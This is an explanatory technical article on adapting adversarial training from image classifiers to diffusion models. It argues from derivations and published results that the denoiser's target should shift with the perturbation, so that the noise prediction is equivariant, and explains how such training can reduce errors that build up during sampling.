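# Adversarial training for diffusion models: why the method used for classifiers has to change

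## What do adversarial training and diffusion training each do?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks robust. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly, within a set bound, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method for classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. A diffusion model instead generates new images, sounds or other data by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

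Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, applied adversarial training to diffusion models to reduce the errors that build up during image generation. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, wanted models that could learn from corrupted data and withstand attacks. The classifier's objective has to change for diffusion models because a classifier should give the same answer when its input changes slightly, while a diffusion model's correct answer changes with the input.

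### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to a natural one but that a network misclassifies. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph too slightly for the change to be visible, and the classifier GoogLeNet put it in a different category. Another network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

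Their explanation was that networks behave too much like linear functions. For example, a classifier's score might be a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Moving each number by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only about 0.02 because most of them cancel, so a small change must be tailored to the network to do much damage.

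Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence against such changes into a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation δ can have any size up to r. For images, the bound usually limits how much each pixel value may change, for instance by 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify it.

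No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much an approximate search misses. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using the network's gradients would not find points with much higher loss. They acknowledged that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

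### How to find the worst perturbation, and what it costs

The cheapest search takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full allowance in that direction:

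x_adv = x + r · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size, usually starting from a random point within the permitted bound. After each step, it moves the image back within the bound if necessary and recomputes the gradient. Repeating the step matters because training on one-step attacks can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. *SORA* (2026), on fast adversarial training, still lists a failure called catastrophic overfitting as a limitation of FGSM training.

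PGD is slow because each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Training against a K-step attack therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) removed most of that overhead by using the same backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. This "free" method then updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. Because each backward pass updates the perturbation only once, the method trains on the same batch of images several times in a row and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. It also uses the last perturbation from each batch as the starting point for the next.

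On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten categories, Shafahi and colleagues obtained these results:

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Against 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |
| Free, each batch used 8 times | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |

Free adversarial training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Networks trained with either method lost eight or nine percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

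### Trading accuracy against robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of how such a loss can be unavoidable. Points lie on a line divided into stripes of width r, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker who can move any point by r can always push it into a neighbouring stripe, where the classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label is wrong half the time, attacked or not, so it is more accurate under attack than the first classifier.

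Their method, TRADES, makes the compromise adjustable by splitting the loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), compares the network's output on the clean image with the correct label. The closeness term compares the output on the clean image with the output on a perturbed copy x′, and the search picks the copy on which the two differ most. The closeness term does not include the label y, so it only requires the output to stay the same when the image is perturbed. This requirement is called invariance, and it fails when copied into a diffusion model.

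The weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. When x′ equals x, the two outputs are identical, so the gradient of the closeness term is zero and a gradient-based search cannot move. TRADES therefore starts the search from a copy of x with a little random noise added, which also matters for the diffusion versions.

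Randomized smoothing dispenses with the search altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took an existing classifier, ran it on many copies of the input with different Gaussian noise added, and returned the most frequent answer. They proved that this majority answer cannot change under any perturbation whose overall length (the square root of the summed squared changes) is below

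R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where s is the standard deviation of the added noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. The guarantee assumes nothing about the classifier underneath. In practice one has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so it holds with high probability and not with certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify 49% of predictions as both correct and stable within a radius of 0.5. The method is relevant here because Briglia and colleagues tested random perturbations alongside adversarial ones.

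Adversarially trained classifiers have improved since then, but they are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, the newest from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the most robust of the 186 classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier got 99.5% of clean images right. Where an ordinary network with the same architecture was available, the average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points across four benchmarks.

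### How a diffusion model learns

Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling data on purpose. Take a clean image x₀ and draw Gaussian noise ε, with one independent value for each number in the image. The noisy image at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + σₜ ε, with σₜ² = 1 − ᾱₜ

The quantity ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, which is often step 1,000. The image therefore fades as the noise level σₜ rises, until almost only noise is left.

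A network called the denoiser receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. Writing ε̂(xₜ, t) for its prediction, the training loss is

the average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

over random images, steps and noise. This is the simplified loss that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, whose model, DDPM, is the usual baseline in work on adversarial training. They also tried having the network predict the clean image directly, and found that this gave worse samples early in their experiments.

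No network could recover the exact noise from xₜ alone, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same xₜ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the prediction that minimizes the squared loss is the average of the possible noises, weighted by their probability given xₜ. Two other useful quantities follow from this average.

One is the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points toward more probable images. For a known clean image x₀, the density of xₜ is a Gaussian centred on √ᾱₜ x₀, and the gradient of its logarithm is −ε/σₜ. Averaging over all the clean images that could have produced xₜ gives the score of the noisy data as a whole:

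score = −ε̂(xₜ, t) / σₜ

The equation is exact for an ideal denoiser and approximate for a trained one. The other quantity is the clean-image estimate, which comes from solving the noising formula for x₀ with the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

For an ideal denoiser, this estimate is the average of all clean images compatible with xₜ. Tweedie's formula relates this average to the score (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

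For example, suppose each data point is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let x₀ = 1, ᾱₜ = 0.64 and ε = 0.5, so that √ᾱₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Given 1.1, an ideal denoiser predicts the average noise over two possibilities: the clean value was +1 and the noise 0.5, or the clean value was −1 and the noise about 3.17. Noise as large as 3.17 is rare, so the probabilities are about 99.25% and 0.75%, and the average noise is 0.52. The score is −0.52/0.6, or about −0.87, which points down from 1.1 toward the likelier values near 0.8. The clean estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.52)/0.8, or 0.985, close to the true value of 1.

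If the noise is raised so that ᾱₜ = 0.04, with x₀ = 1 and ε = 0.5 still, the noisy value is about 0.69 and the ideal clean estimate drops to 0.14. The denoiser is still working correctly, because both clean values are now plausible and their average lies near zero, where no data exist. With photographs, the same averaging produces a blur, which is why a diffusion model does not go from pure noise to a clean image in one step.

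### How it generates an image

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser again and again. One DDPM sampling step, in the form Wang and colleagues use, is

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/σₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + √(1 − αₜ) · z

where αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁ and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The step subtracts a small share of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little new randomness. In the example above, with αₜ = 0.96, the value 1.1 moves to about 1.09, plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The new randomness outweighs the correction in any one step. Over hundreds of steps the random additions partly cancel while the corrections accumulate, and the value settles near +1 or −1.

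Other samplers, such as DDIM, can use far fewer steps. In *ADT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2025) write each step of such samplers as a weighted sum of the current noisy image and the predicted noise. In any sampler, every step after the first starts from the previous step's output, but during training the denoiser receives only real images with correctly added noise. Wang and colleagues set out to reduce this mismatch between training and sampling.

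### Measuring the result

Accuracy means little for a generator, since a new image has no correct label. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. It passes both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and records the network's internal features for each image. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features and computes

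FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower scores are better, and two sets with identical means and covariances score zero. *Structure-Guided Adversarial Training of Diffusion Models*, by Yang, Qian and colleagues, lists a score of 3.17 for the original DDPM on CIFAR-10. Scores from different datasets are not comparable.

FID compares the distributions of features in real and generated images, so a model can score badly even if every image it generates looks good. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the means are about the same, but the standard deviation is 1 for real images and 0.7 for generated ones. The FID is then 0.09 because the generated images vary too little, even if each one could pass for real. Overly smooth images can also worsen the score. When Briglia and colleagues trained their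 robust model on clean photographs, its FID was worse than the baseline's, although its images looked smoother and had less background clutter. Real photographs contain clutter and fine texture, so this result doesn't make FID wrong. A worse FID can reflect lost detail or lost variety as well as visible defects.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Much of the literature on "adversarial" diffusion uses the word as in generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Several methods add such a discriminator to diffusion training. Adversarial diffusion distillation does so to cut the number of sampling steps. Yang and colleagues' discriminator compares how the images in a batch relate to one another, and the one in Shen and colleagues'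 ADT evaluates the sampler's final output. Ochs also uses the word in this sense in *Why Adversarial Diffusion Trains More Stably Than GANs*. Adversarial training for robustness needs no discriminator. For a diffusion model, it adds a perturbation σₜδ to the denoiser's input xₜ, where δ is in units of the noise. By the noising formula, the new input xₜ + σₜδ equals √ᾱₜ x₀ + σₜ(ε + δ), which is the original image with slightly different noise.

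## Why does requiring an unchanged output fail for a diffusion model?

The most direct way to adapt adversarial training to a diffusion model is to take the closeness term from TRADES and put the denoiser in the classifier's place. Training then adds a penalty to the usual denoising loss:

λ · ‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Here λ is a weight, and the inner search looks for the δ that changes the predicted noise most. Models that Briglia and colleagues trained with this penalty generated noisy data far from the training distribution. The penalty pushes the denoiser toward a wrong answer, because the perturbed input contains different noise from the original.

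### How the correct answer moves

The perturbed input xₜ + σₜδ contains the same clean image x₀ with noise ε + δ, so the correct prediction has moved by exactly δ. Suppose the denoiser predicts ε anyway. Putting that prediction into the formula for the clean-image estimate gives

(xₜ + σₜδ − σₜε) / √ᾱₜ = x₀ + σₜδ / √ᾱₜ

The estimate misses the clean image by σₜδ/√ᾱₜ, the whole perturbation rescaled. In the earlier example, with x₀ = 1, ᾱₜ = 0.64 and ε = 0.5, the noisy value was 1.1. A perturbation of δ = 0.5 raises it to 1.4. A denoiser that still predicts 0.5 gives a clean estimate of (1.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1.375, while one that predicts 1.0 gives the correct value of 1.

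The error grows with the noise level. The factor σₜ/√ᾱₜ is 0.75 in this example, about 4.9 when ᾱₜ = 0.04, and 100 when ᾱₜ = 0.0001, near the start of sampling. A denoiser trained to ignore perturbations therefore makes its largest errors in the early sampling steps, when the model determines the overall layout of an image.

Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, the first version of their paper, concluded that adversarial training should enforce invariance in classifiers and equivariance in diffusion models. Equivariance here means that the predicted noise changes by the perturbation:

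ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) = ε̂(xₜ, t) + δ

### It depends on what the network outputs

Substituting the equivariance condition into the clean-image formula gives a simple result. The perturbation adds σₜδ to the input, the denoiser subtracts an extra σₜδ, and the two cancel:

x̂₀(xₜ + σₜδ) = x̂₀(xₜ)

Equivariance of the predicted noise is therefore the same condition as invariance of the clean-image estimate. The corresponding penalties also match, up to a factor that depends on the noise level:

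‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − ε̂(xₜ, t) − δ‖² = (ᾱₜ/σₜ²) · ‖x̂₀(xₜ + σₜδ) − x̂₀(xₜ)‖²

So the contrast between classifiers and diffusion models is partly a matter of what the network outputs. DDPM's network outputs noise, but others output the clean image or a velocity, which Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, define as the clean image minus the noise. They show that any one of these quantities determines the other two once the noisy input is known. Adding δ to the noise changes the correct output as follows:

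| Network output | Change in the correct output |
|---|---|
| Clean image, x₀ | None |
| Noise, ε | +δ |
| Velocity, x₀ − ε | −δ |
| Score, −ε/σₜ | −δ/σₜ |

The TRADES penalty can be copied almost unchanged for networks that output the clean image, such as consistency models, which map noisy images directly to clean ones. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) also trained such networks on perturbed inputs, with the original clean image as the target.

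The choice of output still matters in practice, even though one formula converts each output into the others. A network that outputs noise has to preserve every detail of ε + δ through to its last layer, while one that outputs the clean image can discard those details. Li and He tested the effect of this choice by embedding two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and training a small network, with layers 256 units wide, to generate the data. In 512 dimensions, the network produced reasonable results only when it output clean data. They did not test adversarial training, but their experiment suggests that equivariance may be harder for a small noise-predicting network to learn than the algebra implies.

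### A different equivariance from rotation

In machine learning, "equivariance" usually refers to symmetries such as rotations and reflections. *EquiReg* (Tolooshams, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) defines it more generally: a function f is equivariant if transforming its input by T has the same effect as transforming its output by a matching S, so that f(T(z)) = S(f(z)). For example, a network that outlines objects in a photograph is equivariant under rotation if turning the photograph turns the outlines by the same angle. Briglia and colleagues' condition fits this definition, where T adds σₜδ to the input and S adds δ to the output.

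The justification is different, though. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal score is equivariant under a reflection or rotation when that transformation leaves the data distribution unchanged. For example, if a dataset contains mirror images as often as originals, mirroring a noisy image mirrors its score. Adding arbitrary numbers to the pixels of a photograph does not produce an equally probable photograph, so no symmetry of the data supports the condition for δ.

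Equivariance cannot hold everywhere in a useful model. If it held for every noisy input and every δ, the clean-image estimate would be the same for all inputs at a given noise level, and the model could generate only one image. Equivariance therefore makes sense only as an approximate requirement for small perturbations.

### What happened when researchers tried invariance

Briglia and colleagues first tested the invariance penalty on three-dimensional points, where they could plot the path of each sample. One dataset lay on the tilted plane x + y + z = 30. They trained models on versions with a little noise, with strong noise, and with outliers scattered evenly through the space. An ordinary DDPM learned the plane but also the noise. With the invariance penalty, the paths stayed spread out from start to finish and the generated points ended up completely off the plane. They also compared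 the ordinary model with their equivariant one on a mixture of three Gaussian clusters.

They then moved to images for which they still knew the right answer. They shrank photographs of butterflies to 32 × 32 pixels and found the 25 directions in which the photographs varied most, which accounted for 70% of the variance. They replaced the photographs with new images, sampled so that they varied only in those 25 of the 3,072 possible directions. Any part of a generated image outside this 25-dimensional subspace was therefore an error, and they could measure its size exactly without FID.

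They trained models with invariance weights of 0.3 and 0.03, both on these clean images and on a version in which 90% of the images had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The models didn't learn the distribution properly with either weight. The smaller weight did less damage, as expected if the penalty was the cause.

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with invariance had an FID of 356.9, measured on 50,000 generated images. The ordinary DDPM scored 7.2 and the equivariant model 28.68. A score of 356.9 means the model failed outright, but a single result does not show how small the weight would have to be for the penalty to become harmless. The butterfly experiment is better evidence on that point because it tested two weights, and its exact measure of error makes it easier to interpret.

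### How much should the prediction really move?

The argument for equivariance is based on one known image and its noise. A denoiser receives only their sum, so its best prediction is an average over the image and noise pairs that could have produced that sum. A perturbation δ changes how probable each pair is, so the ideal prediction usually does not shift by exactly δ.

The size of the difference follows from Bayes' rule. When xₜ changes, the log-probability of each candidate clean image x₀ changes at the rate √ᾱₜ(x₀ − x̂₀)/σₜ². Candidates that lie further than the average in the direction of the change become more probable. Graikos and colleagues use this rate to derive the Jacobian of the clean-image estimate, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to every number in the input. In the notation used here,

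∂x̂₀/∂xₜ = (√ᾱₜ/σₜ²) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

where Cov(x₀ | xₜ) is the covariance of the clean images compatible with xₜ, a measure of how much they still differ from one another. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), on reconstructing particle-detector data, contains the same result. Since ε̂ = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ x̂₀)/σₜ, the Jacobian of the ideal noise prediction is

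∂ε̂/∂xₜ = (1/σₜ) · (I − (ᾱₜ/σₜ²) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ))

where I is the identity matrix. For a small δ, the prediction therefore moves by about

δ − (ᾱₜ/σₜ²) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ) δ

Exact equivariance requires the second term to be zero. This holds for every δ only if the covariance is zero, which means xₜ determines x₀ completely. It holds for a particular δ if the remaining candidates do not differ in that direction.

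The earlier example with data at +1 and −1 shows how much the answer can vary. With ᾱₜ = 0.64 and a noisy value of 1.1, the clean value is almost certainly +1, and a perturbation of δ = 0.1 moves the ideal noise prediction by 0.095, close to full equivariance. At a noisy value of 0, both clean values are equally likely. The same perturbation makes +1 more likely, and the clean estimate rises enough that the noise prediction moves by −0.077, in the opposite direction from δ. About a fifth of the noisy values at this noise level lie in the region around 0 where the prediction moves opposite to δ.

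In images, the pattern of the perturbation matters too. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, analysed a patch of N pixels that all share one unknown brightness, drawn from a Gaussian with variance τ². An ideal denoiser estimates the brightness by averaging the noisy pixels. If someone brightens the whole patch evenly, the fraction of the change that goes into the clean estimate, scaled by √ᾱₜ, is

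g = Nᾱₜτ² / (σₜ² + Nᾱₜτ²)

With N = 100, ᾱₜ = 0.5 and τ = 1, g is 0.99. The denoiser assigns almost all of the even brightening to the image, because independent noise rarely raises 100 pixels together, so the noise prediction is almost invariant. If a perturbation instead raises some pixels and lowers others so that the changes add up to zero, the average stays the same. The denoiser then assigns the whole perturbation to noise, and the noise prediction is exactly equivariant.

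Mahajan and colleagues also found the first effect in trained models. They measured how much the clean estimate responds to an even shift in one channel of the compressed images that these models process. At intermediate noise levels, the median response was 0.97 of the shift for a model trained on faces and 0.88 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. The noise prediction absorbed the rest, about 3% and 12% of the shift. In regions that the models had memorized from training images, the median response fell to between 0.41 and 0.58. Memorization leaves fewer plausible clean images, which brings a denoiser closer to equivariance.

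The balance also depends on the noise level. Near the start of sampling, ᾱₜ is so small that the covariance term almost disappears and the ideal prediction is nearly equivariant, even though xₜ contains little information about x₀. Near the end, the covariance itself is small, but so is σₜ². In directions where the data vary smoothly, the covariance term then approaches δ and cancels it. The noise prediction hardly changes because a fine detail in a nearly finished image is more likely to belong to the image than to the noise.

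A strict equivariance penalty would suppress these legitimate responses, and Graikos and colleagues found signs that good generation depends on them. Among three models trained on ImageNet, those with better FID had clean-image estimates that responded more strongly along their main directions of variation. They then trained a small model on randomly perturbed inputs while keeping the clean target fixed, which penalizes such responses in every direction. FID improved when the perturbed inputs had a weight of 0.1, but at a weight of 1 it was worse than without the perturbations.

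### A case that can be solved exactly

Neither condition is exactly right, but only one produces usable models. The calculation below examines why, using one-dimensional Gaussian data, the simplest case with an exact solution. It does not come from any of the papers discussed.

Let the data be single numbers with mean 0 and variance s². The ideal noise prediction is then a constant multiple of the input, so write it as a·xₜ. Let k be the weight of the penalty times the average of δ². Dropping the subscript t, the average denoising loss is

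a²(ᾱs² + σ²) − 2aσ + 1

The equivariance penalty adds k(aσ − 1)², and the invariance penalty adds k(aσ)². Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best a in each case:

- no penalty: a = σ / (ᾱs² + σ²)
- equivariance: a = σ(1 + k) / (ᾱs² + σ²(1 + k))
- invariance: a = σ / (ᾱs² + σ²(1 + k))

If we divide the numerator and denominator of the equivariance solution by 1 + k, we get the no-penalty solution with s² replaced by s²/(1 + k). So the penalized denoiser is the ideal denoiser for a narrower version of the data. If k is the same at all noise levels, the sampler generates that narrower distribution correctly.

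The invariance solution has no such interpretation. It is ideal for data with variance s² + kσ²/ᾱ, which is different at every noise level, so the sampling steps do not agree on what they are generating. It also removes too little noise at each step. The errors accumulate over a full run, which one can calculate for a deterministic sampler such as DDIM in the limit of very small steps. Starting from standard Gaussian noise at ᾱ = 0.0001, with s = 1 and k = 1, the results are:

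| Penalty | Clean estimate for xₜ = 1 at ᾱ = 0.5 | Standard deviation of generated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 1.00 |
| Equivariance | 0.471 | 0.71 |
| Invariance | 0.943 | 8.4 |

In the middle column, the estimates under both penalties are off by 0.236, in opposite directions. Equivariance pulls the estimate toward the mean of the data, while invariance leaves it closer to 1.414, the value from rescaling the input without removing any noise. After a full sampling run, invariance produces a much larger error. It spreads the data over more than eight times its proper range, while equivariance reduces variety somewhat.

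A weaker penalty does less harm. With k = 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.95 for equivariance and 1.46 for invariance. This agrees with the butterfly experiment, in which the model recovered as the invariance weight fell.

The same formulas suggest why the points left the plane. Clean data do not vary perpendicular to the plane, so s = 0 and the ideal denoiser treats any deviation in that direction as noise and removes all of it. The equivariance solution does the same for any k. The invariance solution removes only 1/(1 + k) of the deviation, which is half when k = 1.

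These figures predict how each penalty fails when it is too strong. As k grows, the invariance penalty stops the denoiser from removing noise, and the equivariance penalty pulls every generated value toward the mean. The figures cannot predict an FID, because photographs are not Gaussian and Briglia and colleagues varied the size of δ with the noise level.

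## How can adversarial training reduce errors that build up during sampling?

A denoiser trains on correctly noised real images, but during sampling it works from its own earlier outputs. If one prediction is slightly wrong, the next input differs from the training data, and ordinary training does not teach the denoiser to correct the error. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias", a term from language modelling, where models learn to continue correct text but later have to continue text they generated themselves.

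Adversarial training can help if its perturbations resemble the sampler's errors. Reproducing those errors exactly requires running the sampler during training, which is slow. Researchers therefore approximated them, first with random noise and later with worst-case perturbations.

### How errors accumulate

In one example of the mismatch from *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the early predictions had incoherent shapes. Later steps added teeth, eyes and a tongue but left the shapes mostly unchanged.

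The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, makes the idea precise. Let qₜ be the distribution of real images with noise at step t, and pₜ the distribution that the sampler produces at that step. Wang and colleagues proved that

KL(qₜ₋₁ ‖ pₜ₋₁) ≤ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) + Lₜ

where Lₜ is the error that the step would add even with correct inputs. The bound grows with every step. Because it is only an upper bound, it allows errors to add up without proving that they do.

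They also showed that Lₜ can be close to zero only if the noisy data are Gaussian or consecutive steps are very close together. The sampler draws the output of each step from a Gaussian, which is accurate for real images only when the step is small. Taking fewer steps therefore reduces the number of errors that can accumulate but makes each one larger.

Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, tried to measure how errors build up during sampling. They added noise to real images up to step t, ran the sampler back from there and compared the results with real images. On 32 × 32 ImageNet images, FID rose from 0.98 for runs of 100 steps to 3.54 for runs of 1,000. Accumulated error may account for only part of this rise, because an image at step 100 still shows most of the original and the model has much less to generate in a short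 run.

More direct evidence comes from their other observation, that models trained with 1,000 noise levels mostly got their best FID with 100 to 300 sampling steps. These runs all began from pure noise, and beyond a certain point more steps made the images worse.

### Random noise with the old target

The remedy that Ning and colleagues proposed takes two lines of code. They added a second Gaussian noise vector ξ, scaled by a constant γ, to the denoiser's input:

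√ᾱₜ x₀ + σₜ(ε + γξ)

The denoiser still had to predict only ε, not the extra noise added to its input. This method is called input perturbation, and ADM-IP is ADM, a widely used diffusion model, trained this way. On four datasets, ADM-IP with 80 sampling steps had a better FID than ADM with 1,000.

This success is surprising, because a target that stays put is the same mistake as in the invariance penalty. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example from the previous section, the best denoiser under input perturbation multiplies its input by

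a = σ / (ᾱs² + σ²(1 + γ²))

This is the invariance solution with a smaller k, equal to γ². With γ = 0.1, k is 0.01, and a deterministic sampler generates data with a standard deviation of 1.04, where the correct value is 1. With k = 1, the standard deviation was 8.4.

The type of sampler matters too. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, as DDPM does, the same calculation gives 1.005 instead of 1.04. The fresh noise gradually replaces the part of the input that carries earlier errors. The example therefore predicts that input perturbation should do more harm with deterministic samplers, at least when they take many steps. The FIDs that Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 fit that prediction:

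| Sampler | Training | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDDPM (adds fresh noise) | Ordinary | 10.58 | 4.34 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| IDDPM (adds fresh noise) | Input perturbation | 7.81 | 3.42 | 2.83 | 2.73 |
| DDIM (deterministic) | Ordinary | 6.80 | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| DDIM (deterministic) | Input perturbation | 4.58 | 4.89 | 6.69 | 8.44 |

With DPM-Solver, another deterministic sampler, input perturbation raised FID at 50 steps from 3.12 to 10.91.

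The Gaussian example also suggests why input perturbation helped DDIM at 20 steps. A deterministic sampler that takes large steps makes the distribution of samples too narrow, and input perturbation widens it, so the two errors partly cancel. But the example doesn't explain the result at five steps, where the cancellation should help most, yet input perturbation worsened DDIM's FID from 29.30 to 43.15.

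Ning and colleagues also tested a variant called DDPM-y, which changed the training target. The denoiser received the same noisier inputs but had to predict all the noise in them, rescaled to unit variance. It did worse than an ordinary DDPM. However, random noise is a special case. Adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise just produces slightly stronger Gaussian noise, so DDPM-y amounts to ordinary training with the wrong noise level attached to each image. We can't conclude from this result that the equivariant target would fail when the perturbation depends on the image and the model.

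### The worst case over distributions

The sampler's errors need not be Gaussian, so Wang and colleagues wanted a method that did not assume they were. Ideally, the denoiser would train on inputs from pₜ, the sampler's own distribution, but they judged that this would take too much computation. They instead assumed that pₜ lies near the true distribution qₜ and trained the denoiser against the worst distribution in that neighbourhood, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation.

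For each sampling step, training minimizes the error under the worst-case input distribution q̃, chosen from all distributions whose KL divergence from qₜ is at most some radius ρ. A step with no error would turn inputs from q̃ into correct outputs from qₜ₋₁.

If training succeeds, errors stop accumulating. Suppose the worst-case error of every step is at most ρ, and the sampler starts within ρ of the correct distribution. The first step's inputs then come from a distribution that training covered, so its output is also within ρ of the correct distribution. The same argument applies to every later step, up to the finished image. The error bound therefore stays at ρ, whereas the earlier bound grew with each step. This condition is hard to meet because a larger ρ covers more of the sampler's errors but also makes the worst case harder to learn.

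### From distributions to a perturbed loss

Nobody can search over all distributions of images, so the objective needs a form that a computer can handle. The derivation has three steps.

1. The output of a sampling step is Gaussian with a fixed variance. The KL error therefore depends on the model only through the squared error of the predicted mean.
2. Wang and colleagues consider altered distributions in which xₜ₋₁ still depends on x₀ and xₜ as it does in ordinary diffusion. The mean then depends only on the input and the clean-image estimate, so the squared error reduces to a multiple of ‖x̂₀ − x₀‖².
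3. Any input from the worst distribution equals an ordinary noisy image plus some displacement, xₜ + σₜδ. Its clean image is still x₀, so the noise it contains is ε + δ.

Together these steps give Theorem 1 of their paper. It states that for some δ, which depends on the image and its noise, the distributional problem is equivalent to minimising the average of

‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − (ε + δ)‖²

The target moves because the aim is to correct drift. When a sampler's input has drifted, the model should treat the drift as noise and remove it, so that sampling still leads toward the original clean image.

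### From some δ to the worst δ

Theorem 1 does not tell us which δ to use. Wang and colleagues therefore trained against the worst one within a fixed size η:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − (ε + δ)‖² ], with σₜ‖δ‖ ≤ η

The paper describes adversarial training as equivalent to the distributional problem, but this last step gives only a surrogate for it. A limit on KL divergence applies to the distribution as a whole, so the worst distribution may move a few images a long way and leave the rest unchanged. The final loss moves every image, but by at most η. If the δ of Theorem 1 always stayed within η, the final loss would be at least as large as the distributional loss, so minimising it would be a cautious way to reduce both. If δ sometimes exceeds η, the final loss doesn't cover those cases, and because the loss is squared, a few large errors can dominate the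 average.

Proposition 6 of the paper is meant to show that δ is usually small enough. It states that the perturbation has size at most η with probability at least

1 − √(2(1 − ᾱₜ)/η)

When 1 − ᾱₜ exceeds η/2, this expression is negative, so it gives no information as a lower bound on a probability. This happens over much of the range, since 1 − ᾱₜ rises almost to 1 at the noisiest steps. With η = 0.4, the bound is informative only where 1 − ᾱₜ is below 0.2. The proof in the paper's appendix places η outside the square root, which lowers that threshold to 0.08.

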